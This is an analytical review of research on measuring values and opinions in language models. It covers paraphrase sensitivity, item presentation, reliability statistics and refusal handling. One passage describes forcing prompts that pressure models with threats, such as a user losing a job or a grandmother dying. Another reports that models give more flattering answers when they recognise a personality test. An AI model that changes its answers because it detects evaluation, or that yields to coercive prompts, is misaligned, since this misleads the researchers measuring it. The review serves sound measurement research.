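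Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, checked their paraphrases by having people answer them. Three undergraduates completed the PVQ-40 in the original and the paraphrased wording and chose the same option 95% of the time. This check suits a questionnaire well because it compares the answers as well as the sentences. However, it involved only three students, who may have remembered their earlier answers. Du and colleagues also used software to score how similar each paraphrase was to its original, with an average of 0.87. This is weaker evidence, since two sentences that differ only by a "not" share nearly all their words and can still score highly.

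### How consistent are models across paraphrases?

For every version of a question, Moore and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, such as supporting or opposing euthanasia. They then calculated how far the versions lay from their common centre:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{JS}(C \,\|\, P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of answer probabilities for version $i$, and $C$ is the set closest, on average, to all $n$ versions. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. With two possible answers, $D$ is largest, about 0.46, when a model is certain of one answer on half the versions and of the opposite answer on the rest. Moore and colleagues applied the same measure to related questions on one topic (is euthanasia morally acceptable, and should it be legal?), to multiple-choice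 answers compared with written arguments, and to translations.

GPT-4o and the open models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all four comparisons, although Paul Röttger and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that a few models were fairly inconsistent across paraphrases. On controversial American topics, the large models were at least as consistent as people (81 people answered paraphrases and 84 answered related questions). For related questions, the average $D$, which is lower when answers are more consistent, was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3 70B. Consistency varied widely by topic. Llama 3's $D$ was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Most models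 were also somewhat less consistent when they wrote arguments than when they picked an option.

The comparison with people favours the models, however, because Moore and colleagues entered each person's single answer as a probability of 1 but used the models' full probabilities. Suppose a model supports a policy with a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.45 in another. Its preferred answer has flipped, but $D$ is only about 0.04, compared with 0.46 for a person who switches from yes to no. (This calculation uses natural logarithms and the square root of each divergence, which reproduces the stated maximum.) A researcher who recorded only the model's top answer would see the same flip in both cases.

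The measure may also explain why Moore and colleagues found that base models, which have had no instruction tuning, were more consistent than their tuned versions, especially on related questions. A model that splits its probability almost evenly on every question gets a low $D$ without responding to the content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw such even splits in untuned models once they averaged over option orders. In contrast to Moore and colleagues' result, Kandlinger and colleagues found that instruction tuning halved the variation across equivalent answer scales.

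Du and colleagues tested four smaller models, GLM4-9B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the PVQ-40 itself. They asked each item ten times in the original wording and ten times in each of five paraphrases written by Llama 3 70B. The table shows the flip rate, the share of items on which a model changed its answer during the ten repetitions of one wording.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases |
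|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |

Paraphrasing did not make the models noisier overall, because three of the four were already noisy. The flip rate is also a strict measure. If an item counts as flipped when even one of ten answers deviates, a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will flip on about 65% of items, although its average score hardly moves. Individual paraphrases differed more than the averages suggest, and Qwen's flip rate was 25% on one paraphrased set and 62.5% on another.

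The flip rate only compares answers to repetitions of the same wording, so Du and colleagues also counted how often a model's answer to an altered item matched its most common answer to the original. Mistral 7B never changed its answer to an identical prompt, but its answers to altered items on the PVQ-40 matched in only 20.51% of cases. The alterations included spelling mistakes and changed answer options as well as paraphrases, so rewording alone may not explain the mismatches. Still, the result shows that a model can look perfectly reliable when one prompt is repeated, even if small changes to that prompt would alter most of its answers.

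### Eight prompts for one survey question

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, gave 249 WVS questions to six models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to find out which age groups the models resemble. They wrote eight prompts per question, varying the question numbering, the format of the options ("1: Trust completely" or "1 represents Trust completely") and the order of the parts. The wording of the question stayed the same, so these changes are milder than a paraphrase.

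The eight prompts did not all produce the same answer on 56.3% of the questions. On 95.5%, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. A question can count toward both figures, since one different answer out of eight is enough for the first and five answers on or next to the most common option are enough for the second.

Consider the WVS statement "The only acceptable religion is my religion", with options from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"), and two invented sets of eight answers:

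| Answers to the eight prompts | All the same? | Most common answer or its neighbours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | No | 8 of 8 | 2.13 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | No | 6 of 8 | 2.63 |

Both sets count towards both percentages. In the first set, seven prompts lead the model to agree, and the average describes its answer well. The second set contains every possible answer, and its most common answer is "agree", but its average is closer to "disagree".

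The 95.5% figure is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it looks. On a question with two options, every set of answers passes the test, and on a four-point scale the most common answer and its neighbours cover at least half the scale. The test is demanding only on the ten-point items. Liu and colleagues also report a more informative result, that at least six of the eight prompts led to the most common answer on 68.1% of questions. On the remaining questions, almost a third of the total, three or more prompts led to other answers.

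Liu and colleagues used the average over all eight prompts as the model's answer. This is better than relying on one prompt because it reduces the effect of any single wording. But if the answers are spread out, the average depends on which eight prompts the researchers wrote, which matters when the age groups being compared have similar scores. The models also ran at temperature 1, so some of the variation would have appeared even with eight identical prompts.

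### He, she, they or you

Changing a pronoun seems a smaller step than paraphrasing a sentence. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the "he" and "she" of the PVQ portraits with "they" and changed the answer options from "like me" to "like them". They used models to simulate people with invented profiles and asked the model to judge "this person", so "me" would have referred to the wrong respondent.

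The new wording is ambiguous because "them" refers both to the person in the portrait, as in "important to them", and to the simulated respondent, as in "not like them". The original form uses "him" for the first and "me" for the second. Lim and colleagues report that the new options, which differ from the originals by only one word each, led to better results. Replacing "he" with "she" keeps the value in the portrait the same, but a model may associate ambition or care more strongly with one gender, and a study that uses only one version cannot detect this.

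### Is it the language or the wording?

If a model scores differently on a Spanish questionnaire than on the English original, the cause could be the language or the translator's choices. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the Political Compass, an online test of 62 political statements. It places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large answered every statement four times in English, Spanish and French.

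The researchers used the official translations as well as new Spanish and French versions, which the translation program DeepL produced from the English. They also paraphrased the test in all three languages by translating it into German and back. They judged the paraphrases by how many words the old and new versions shared, which measures changes in wording but not in meaning. The table gives the difference between the Spanish and English scores on the economic axis. A positive number means the model was further to the right in Spanish. Asterisks mark differences that did not depend on just a few statements, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested by recalculating the scores from random selections of statements.

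| Model | Official translation | DeepL translation | Paraphrases in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13* | 2.66* | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91* |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03* |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47* |
| Mistral Large | −1.72* | −1.19 | −1.56* |

Poor translation does not explain these results. The official and DeepL columns are similar, although DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently. Across both axes and all pairs of languages, 12 of the 13 robust differences survived the switch to DeepL. The largest change was in French, where GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −5.65 to −0.87. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked the official Spanish items for changes in meaning before they looked at any answers. They flagged ten, and removing them did not reverse any of the robust differences between Spanish and English.

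The paraphrases changed the results much more. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and three models that had barely moved now shifted to the left, probably because the English scores had moved. Rewording the English test alone moved four models 0.91 to 2.47 points to the right, though the researchers collected those answers in a separate session. A comparison with English depends on how the English test is worded, so researchers need to try several wordings in each language before attributing a difference to language. Some differences did persist across versions. For example, GPT-4o was more libertarian in French than in English by 2.41 points with the official version, 2.00 with DeepL and 2.42 with the paraphrases.

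These shifts occurred even though the average answers to the original and reworded English statements correlated at 0.92. The economic score is based on only 18 statements, and five of them accounted for 57% of the total movement between English and official Spanish. The PVQ-RR measures each value with only three items, so the translation of a single item could have a larger effect there.

Other studies disagree about how much language matters. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Helwe and colleagues (2025), who found that changing the language shifted fifteen models' answers about two and a half times as far as assigning a nationality did. They also cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found very few differences between five Western European languages. But Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of fifteen models that passed their robustness tests, which probably also removed the models most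 sensitive to wording. Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent across translations, but they measured how far the answer probabilities moved on each question. Small moves in the same direction look minor on that measure but add up in a total score.

A translation can also carry over the assumptions of the original's culture. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, therefore compared translated moral dilemmas with dilemmas from an earlier dataset, for which two members of the team had collected judgements separately in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They tested 13 open models and scored how well the models' choices matched the majority judgement of each language's speakers (1 is a perfect match). On the dilemmas that needed no translation, the score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in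 Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation errors cannot explain these gaps, but the low Hindi score does not necessarily reflect different values. The models may understand Hindi less well, or the Hindi speakers may have agreed less with one another.

Farid and colleagues also gave the MFQ to models in these languages, but they base their argument on the dilemmas because earlier studies had found that models answer psychological questionnaires unreliably. They cite a 2025 study by Meltem Aksoy that found different moral-foundation profiles in eight languages. The dilemma results are a reason for caution about such profiles. In the translated dilemmas, words about care and harm predicted whether a model would permit an action in four of the six languages. In the native dilemmas, where Farid and colleagues used people's MFQ-2 scores instead of word counts, care did not predict the models' choices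 in any language.

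## Does it matter whether the items are asked one at a time or all together?

Someone filling in a paper questionnaire can read all the items, look back at earlier answers, notice that two items are nearly the same, and guess what the test is about. A language model can use only the text of the current conversation, so the researcher decides how much of the questionnaire is available for each answer.

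### Three ways to present a questionnaire

Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, which describes a software package for giving questionnaires to models, distinguish three presentations. In a single-item presentation, each question starts a new conversation. In a battery, one prompt contains all the questions and the model answers them in one reply. In a sequential presentation, the questions follow one another in the same chat. For the 57 items of the PVQ-RR, the difference looks like this:

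| Presentation | Text available when the model answers item 20 | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | Item 20 | 57 |
| Battery | All 57 items and the answers to items 1–19 | 1 |
| Sequential | Items 1–20 and the answers to items 1–19 | 57 |

When a model answers a battery of items in one reply, everything it has already written influences the next token. Later answers can therefore depend on earlier ones but not the reverse, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCBO* in a study of how to group survey questions. Shuffling the items can change the answers in a battery or a chat, but not in single-item prompts, since each contains only one item.

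The choice often depends on how much computation each format needs. In a test with 16 questions, Kreutner and colleagues needed 723 input tokens per simulated respondent to ask all the questions in one prompt, 4,288 to ask each one separately, and 8,216 to ask them in a chat, which resends the whole conversation with every question. With Llama 3.3 70B, the full runs took about one and a half, three and a half, and nine and a half hours, respectively. However, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* that when all the items are in one long prompt, a model with a small context window may lose part of it, and the model may give less attention to each item.

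### The PVQ-RR in five presentations

Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, compared these presentations on a value questionnaire. The three Lancaster University researchers gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o mini at temperature 1, with gender-neutral items. They used separate prompts, one prompt with all 57 items, and one continuing chat, and they ran the last two in the printed order and in shuffled order. Each of the five schemes has 300 complete runs. (They also tested temperature, model and gendered wording, but only with the single long prompt.)

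Their prompt asked the model to rate how well each statement matched the personality style its creators wanted it to have. The scores therefore reflect the model's account of its creators' intentions, and may differ from scores obtained with an ordinary PVQ instruction.

The model had to answer from 1 to 6, but the reported averages run from 0.00 to 5.00, and Hyland and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. They probably subtracted 1 from every rating, since the appendix describes one set of answers as "0 or 1". If so, adding 1 to each score restores the original scale, and the differences between schemes stay the same. The table gives selected scores as reported, along with the number of values whose Cronbach's alpha reached 0.60, the threshold that Hyland and colleagues took from Schwartz's work.

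| Value | Separate prompts | One prompt | One prompt, shuffled | One chat | One chat, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism-concern | 4.89 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| Benevolence-caring | 4.47 | 4.61 | 4.87 | 4.61 | 4.71 |
| Self-direction-thought | 2.55 | 3.61 | 4.39 | 3.74 | 3.99 |
| Security-societal | 1.71 | 2.79 | 3.07 | 4.28 | 3.37 |
| Tradition | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.01 | 3.27 | 2.65 |
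| Power-dominance | 0.17 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Power-resources | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 0.87 |
| Values with alpha of 0.60 or more | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The top and bottom of the ranking hardly depend on how the items are asked. Universalism-concern and universalism-tolerance are the top two values in all five columns, and the two power values are always the bottom two. The order in between changes a great deal. Societal security ranks 15th of 19 with separate prompts but ties for fifth in the chat with the printed order, where its score is 2.57 points higher, about half the length of the scale. Tradition's score rises by 1.77 points.

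Centring removes only part of this difference. The average over all 19 values is 2.92 with separate prompts and 3.64 in the chat, so 0.72 points of each rise come from a general increase. The centred score for societal security still rises by 1.85 points, from −1.21 to +0.64, far more than the 0.29 points that separate the top five values in Rozen and colleagues' human benchmark.

### Why separate prompts give an alpha of zero

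Hyland and colleagues read the zero in the first column as evidence that "some surrounding context is important for coherent value-based reasoning", and they used the single long prompt for the rest of their study. But alpha cannot support that conclusion. The variance of a total score consists of the variances of the items plus the covariances between them:

$$\sigma_X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}$$

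Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of items $i$ and $j$, which is positive when respondents who rate one item highly also rate the other highly. Substituting this into the formula for alpha gives

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}}{\sigma_X^2}$$

so alpha is zero whenever the covariances are zero.

In the Lancaster study, each run counts as one respondent. With separate prompts, the model receives the same 57 texts in every run and the software draws each answer independently, so a high rating on the first tradition item doesn't make a high rating on the second more likely. The covariances between items, and therefore alpha, are then zero apart from chance, whatever the answers are. With 300 runs and three items per value, chance alone would typically move alpha up or down by about 0.1. The 19 alphas that Hyland and colleagues report for separate prompts lie between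 −0.14 and 0.13.

Alpha is high among people because people differ from one another, and repeated runs of the same prompt lack those differences. If the prompt described a different person in each run, asking the items in separate prompts could also produce a high alpha.

Alpha can mislead badly here, as two invented respondents show. If a model rates each of three benevolence items 5 in 90% of runs and 4 in the rest, independently for each item, its answers are steady and sensible but its alpha is 0. If a program picks a random number from 1 to 6 for the first item and copies it to the other two, its alpha is 1, although it has no priorities. The first case resembles universalism-concern in the single long prompt, where the model gave almost nothing but top ratings and alpha was −0.01 because the ratings hardly varied.

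Within one prompt or chat, ratings can vary together because the model recognizes that two items concern the same value, matches its earlier answers, or simply continues a run of high ratings. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *CAPE* that earlier answers influence later ones. They gave models a 120-item personality inventory in one continuing chat, and the models chose option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", only two or three times. When the researchers altered the chat history so that every earlier answer appeared to be (c), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose (c) for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. No real questionnaire run would contain such a uniform history, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the influence normally is.

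In the Lancaster scores, separate prompts gave the widest spread of ratings, which Hyland and colleagues count against them. For face (one's public image), the standard deviation was 1.65 with separate prompts and 0.53 with one shared prompt. The average of three independent ratings on a six-point scale cannot have a standard deviation above 1.44, so the 1.65 must pool the individual ratings of all three items. It probably reflects different answers to the three face statements more than unstable answers to each one. In the shared prompt, the ratings of these statements lay much closer together, which could mean that the model recognised their common theme or that it repeated a number.

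A simple check that could help separate them is to calculate alpha for sets of three items that belong to different values. If these alphas were also high, the ratings would be rising and falling together whatever the items measured.

Hyland and colleagues also found that shuffling the items lowered many of the alphas, and they conclude that related items should appear together. However, the printed PVQ-RR already spreads the three items for each value across the questionnaire, so related items weren't together before shuffling either. Shuffling does change which answers come before each item, which adds variation that the items for one value don't share. This alone would lower alpha.

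### Are answers given together more accurate?

Comparing models' answers with those of real respondents avoids the problem with alpha. Kreutner and colleagues had ten open models imitate 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey. Each simulated participant rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The study presented the questions in three ways and repeated each three times, producing 10.8 million answers.

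The researchers compared the spread of models' answers within demographic groups with the spread among real people, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance was 14.73 points with single items and 13.56 with a battery, about 8% lower. The average error for individual participants hardly changed (17.87 against 17.67). The best format varied among smaller models, with Gemma 3 4B coming closest to people with single items and Phi-4-mini in a sequential chat.

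Li and colleagues tried to make use of the dependence between answers. They had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.7-Max, predict how people had answered the WVS and three other surveys. They put related questions in the same prompt, with the easier ones first, so that a predicted answer about the importance of religion could inform a later one about same-sex marriage. This cut token use by more than half and was generally more accurate than asking one question per prompt. However, the grouped prompts also included more of the respondent's known answers, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

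Both experiments simulate particular people, whose answers are correlated, so dependence between the model's answers helps the simulation. A study of the model's own priorities has no human answers to match, and the same dependence makes its scores harder to interpret. Three ratings of tradition items from one prompt may contain little more information than one rating. The correlations between values that Rozen and colleagues calculated across 300 runs also depend on their decision to put all 57 items into one prompt. With separate calls and an unchanged prompt, those correlations would have been close to zero, for the same reason that alpha would have been.

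### More items, more flattering answers

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied the number of items per prompt in steps from 1 to 20. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, with ratings from 1 to 5, and started a new conversation for each prompt. The table gives GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials and the size of each change in standard deviations of human scores.

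| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

People generally regard the first four traits as desirable and neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and distress, as undesirable. All five scores moved in the desirable direction, and every other model's scores did the same to some degree. When the number of items per prompt went from 1 to 10, the average change was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 70B, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2 70B.

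Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to recognise a personality test. When shown five randomly chosen items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 answered correctly more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. The researchers also told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then asked a single question. Its scores shifted about as much as they had with five items in the prompt, and it could not have been matching earlier answers because the prompt contained none. Shuffling or paraphrasing the items made little difference. Reversing the wording of all the items reduced GPT-4's shift to 0.54 standard deviations, which suggests that a habit of agreeing explains only part of the shift.

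The single-item scores may not be unbiased. Most of them lie close to 3, the neutral midpoint. GPT-4 may have stayed neutral when an isolated statement looked like a question about an AI's feelings, and taken the role of a respondent once the prompt looked like a questionnaire. The scores depend on the number of items under both this interpretation and Salecha and colleagues', but only theirs implies that the longer prompt distorts them.

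High reliability coefficients would not reveal a general pull towards likeable answers. Salecha and colleagues report alphas above 0.8 for the individual traits and above 0.93 for all 100 items. With 20 items per trait, an alpha of 0.8 requires an average correlation of only about 0.17 between items, and 0.93 over 100 items requires about 0.12. If the actual alphas were close to these minimums, items from different traits correlated almost as strongly as items from the same trait, as one would expect if such a pull affected them all.

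The Lancaster scores do not follow the same pattern. Fourteen of the 19 values scored higher with all items in one prompt than with separate prompts, including both power values, which few people would consider flattering. The power scores could hardly have fallen, though, since GPT-4o mini had rated power at or near the minimum. The Lancaster prompt also mentioned a personality style in every scheme, so a model that reacts to being tested would have reacted from the first item.

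### What if a conversation comes before the questionnaire?

Text unrelated to values can also come before an item. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested 21 models with the PVQ-40 after short conversations about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. A second copy of the same model played the human user. After three messages, they asked each of the 40 items as a separate continuation of the same conversation, so no answer could influence another, and recorded the answer option with the highest probability.

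For models without an assigned persona, Kovač and colleagues measured ipsative stability, the correlation between a model's ranking of the ten values after one conversation and its ranking after another. It is 1 if the ranking never changes. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored 0.84, Qwen 72B 0.73, the chat version of Llama 2 70B 0.47, and the untuned version 0.17. The higher scores weaken the Lancaster argument that a model needs the other items in view to answer coherently, since Mixtral ranked the values fairly consistently even though it answered each item separately. The lower scores mean that a conversation about chess or poetry is enough to change how some models rank the values.

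The models were much less stable when they played characters. Kovač and colleagues assigned them 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction or 50 famous people. They measured rank-order stability, which shows whether, for example, the characters who value tradition most after one conversation still do so after another, and averaged it over the ten values. Mixtral, the most stable model, scored 0.43 with the fictional characters and 0.50 with the famous people. In long-term studies of people, stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The researchers note that this comparison favours the models, because the people were retested after years and the models only after a change of topic.

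Mixtral's rank-order stability with the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15 when conversations had 43 messages instead of three. Its ipsative stability stayed high, so each character's values stayed in a consistent order from topic to topic, but the characters had become more alike. A researcher who gives Mixtral the PVQ at the end of a long role-play would therefore learn less about how Gandalf and Sauron differ than one who gives it at the start.

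## How do instructions, system prompts and refusals change the profile?

Chat models often respond to a questionnaire item by saying that they have no personal opinions, so many researchers tell the model it must choose an option. Others instruct the model to answer honestly, make a good impression or speak as a particular person. These instructions don't change the item, but they affect how many ratings a researcher collects and how high the ratings are.

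### Forcing an answer

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the practice of forcing a model to choose an answer. They used the Political Compass, a test of 62 political statements with four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. By February 2024, twelve articles had reported language models' results on the test, and ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. Some researchers argued that forcing a choice reveals a model's inherent biases. Others forced one because they could not score a reply without it.

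Röttger and colleagues first tested ten models without the forcing instruction. In January 2024 they gave the statements and the four options, at temperature zero, to three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The older Mistral 7B gave the most, with valid answers to 75.8% of the statements.

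The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But 63 presented arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to respond. Most of these replies took positions that cannot be marked on a four-point scale with no midpoint.

The experiment then tested four forcing instructions with increasing pressure. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". In the strongest, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not comply. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of them, while the older Mistral 7B gave 100% valid answers under all four. Both versions of GPT-3.5 reached at least 80.6%. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but not with those that mentioned bad consequences. A researcher who uses one forcing sentence for every model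 will therefore get nearly complete data from some and almost none from others. This experiment counted valid answers, so it does not show whether a model picks a different option when the pressure increases.

Small changes to the question before each statement changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues tested the older Mistral 7B and the newer GPT-3.5 with nine close variants of "What is your opinion on the following proposition", keeping the threat of a lost job so that the models would answer. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective", but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statements. GPT-3.5 moved about as far between two other variants. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020, although both models always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.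 GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing across variants on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

Finally, GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and podcast remarks about the same statements. The prompt still required a clear stance, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, with at least 99% accuracy against human labels. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed in most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed in most of its written texts. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

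Random noise would have produced changes in both directions. The one-way pattern suggests that either the list of options made the models more likely to agree or the request for an essay made them more likely to disagree, but the experiment does not show which. Röttger and colleagues prefer open-ended prompts because real users seldom give a chatbot a survey. But GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself across different writing tasks on 13 statements, and Mistral did so on 10, so the written texts did not show settled opinions either.

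### How often do newer models refuse?

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports refusal rates for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. The study used 47 questions from the 2023–2024 wave of the European Social Survey. Twenty-one of them form a short PVQ, and the others cover trust, politics, climate change, gay rights and gender equality. Because some questions have several versions, each model received 53 prompts, each repeated 20 times. The prompts asked for a whole number on the scale but did not forbid other replies, and the system prompt was empty.

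The table gives the share of replies that were refusals or otherwise invalid. The last column leaves out the eight questions that at least one model refused in all 20 attempts.

| Model | All questions | Without the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 11.2% | 11.4% |
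| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These rates are far below those of the GPT models in 2024. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since a portrait of someone who likes surprises is easier to rate than a political slogan, and many of the survey's scales have a midpoint. The refusal rate fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 but more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

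People also skip questions. The average respondent gave valid answers to 45.4 of the 47 questions, leaving about 3.4% missing. People most often skipped the question about their own left-right position (14.9%) and the one about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). Both were among the questions that at least one model never answered.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered seven of the 53 prompts, and its refusal rate drops by more than half when the eight questions are left out. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered every question at least once, and its refusals are spread over so many questions that leaving out those eight hardly changes its rate. Sonnet's refusals therefore remove particular topics from its profile, while Mistral Medium's mostly reduce the number of ratings per question.

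### What happens to the missing ratings?

A researcher can leave refused items out, score them as neutral or ask again. Suppose a researcher gives a model twelve PVQ-RR items, three for each of four values, and the model refuses two of the items about power over people. It gives 6, 6, 6 for benevolence, 5, 5, 5 for self-direction, 3, 3, 2 for tradition and a single 2 for power. The neutral score on the 1 to 6 scale is 3.5. When asked again with a firmer instruction, the model rates both missing items 1. The table shows the centred scores.

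| Value | Refused items left out | Scored as neutral | Asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | +1.70 | +1.83 | +2.25 |
| Self-direction-thought | +0.70 | +0.83 | +1.25 |
| Tradition | −1.63 | −1.50 | −1.08 |
| Power-dominance | −2.30 | −1.17 | −2.42 |

With neutral scoring, power overtakes tradition. The benevolence score also changes by up to 0.55 points, because filling the two gaps differently changes the average used for centring, even though the model rated all three benevolence items the same way each time.

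Wightman and colleagues found that leaving out eight questions lowered some models' similarity to people. They scored the similarity between a model and a person by dividing the distance between their ratings by the number of answer options, subtracting the result from 1, and averaging over the questions. Without the eight questions, the score fell from 0.607 to 0.581 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.614 to 0.584 for Mistral Medium 3.5 with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 0.75. Both drops were larger than the average gap between men and women in similarity to the models, which was 0.0095. Differences between groups of people remained stable when the researchers resampled the models' answers, but the absolute scores did not, and they conclude that a single score for one model means little.

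Scoring refusals as neutral answers would also make a model that refuses often seem to share most people's values, because the midpoint is never far from anyone's answer. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the midpoint is 1.2 points away from them on average and an end point is 2 points away, so the similarity scores are 0.76 and 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often chose the midpoint themselves, had the two highest similarity scores in the study.

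When a model refuses to give a rating, the effect of asking again depends on the prompt. Repeating the identical prompt until the model gives a rating produces the same expected average as leaving out the refusals, since both methods keep only the runs in which the model answered. At temperature zero, the model should refuse again. A firmer prompt will produce more ratings, but the results will then mix ratings given under different instructions.

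Repeated runs can also hide refusals. Wightman and colleagues kept a question if every model answered it at least once in 20 attempts, and used each model's most common answer. A model that refused 19 times could therefore count as much in the comparison as one that answered all 20 times.

### Which instructions produce human-like profiles?

Rozen and colleagues tested how the instructions before a complete PVQ-RR affect the ranking of the values and the correlations between them. They compared five prompts, with 300 runs for each model, prompt and temperature. The basic prompt asked only for ratings. The other four added a sentence about who was answering:

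- The demographic prompt gave a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt contained a description of two or three sentences that the model had written earlier.
- The name prompt gave a title and a surname, chosen from five ethnic groups.
- The value anchor prompt told the model to answer as a person who stresses one value, for example "obeying all rules and laws".

Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the nineteen values much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8, but the correlation for GPT-4 with the basic prompt was very low. With the value anchor instruction, GPT-4 put power-dominance last, as people do, and benevolence near the top. The instruction also changed the spread of GPT-4's answers.

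The correlations between values differed more. For each set of 300 runs, Rozen and colleagues drew a map that places values close together if their scores rise and fall together. On a map of people's scores, the values form Schwartz's circle. The researchers rotated and scaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances that remained. A sum of 0 would mean identical maps. The table gives the results at temperature 0.7.

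| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
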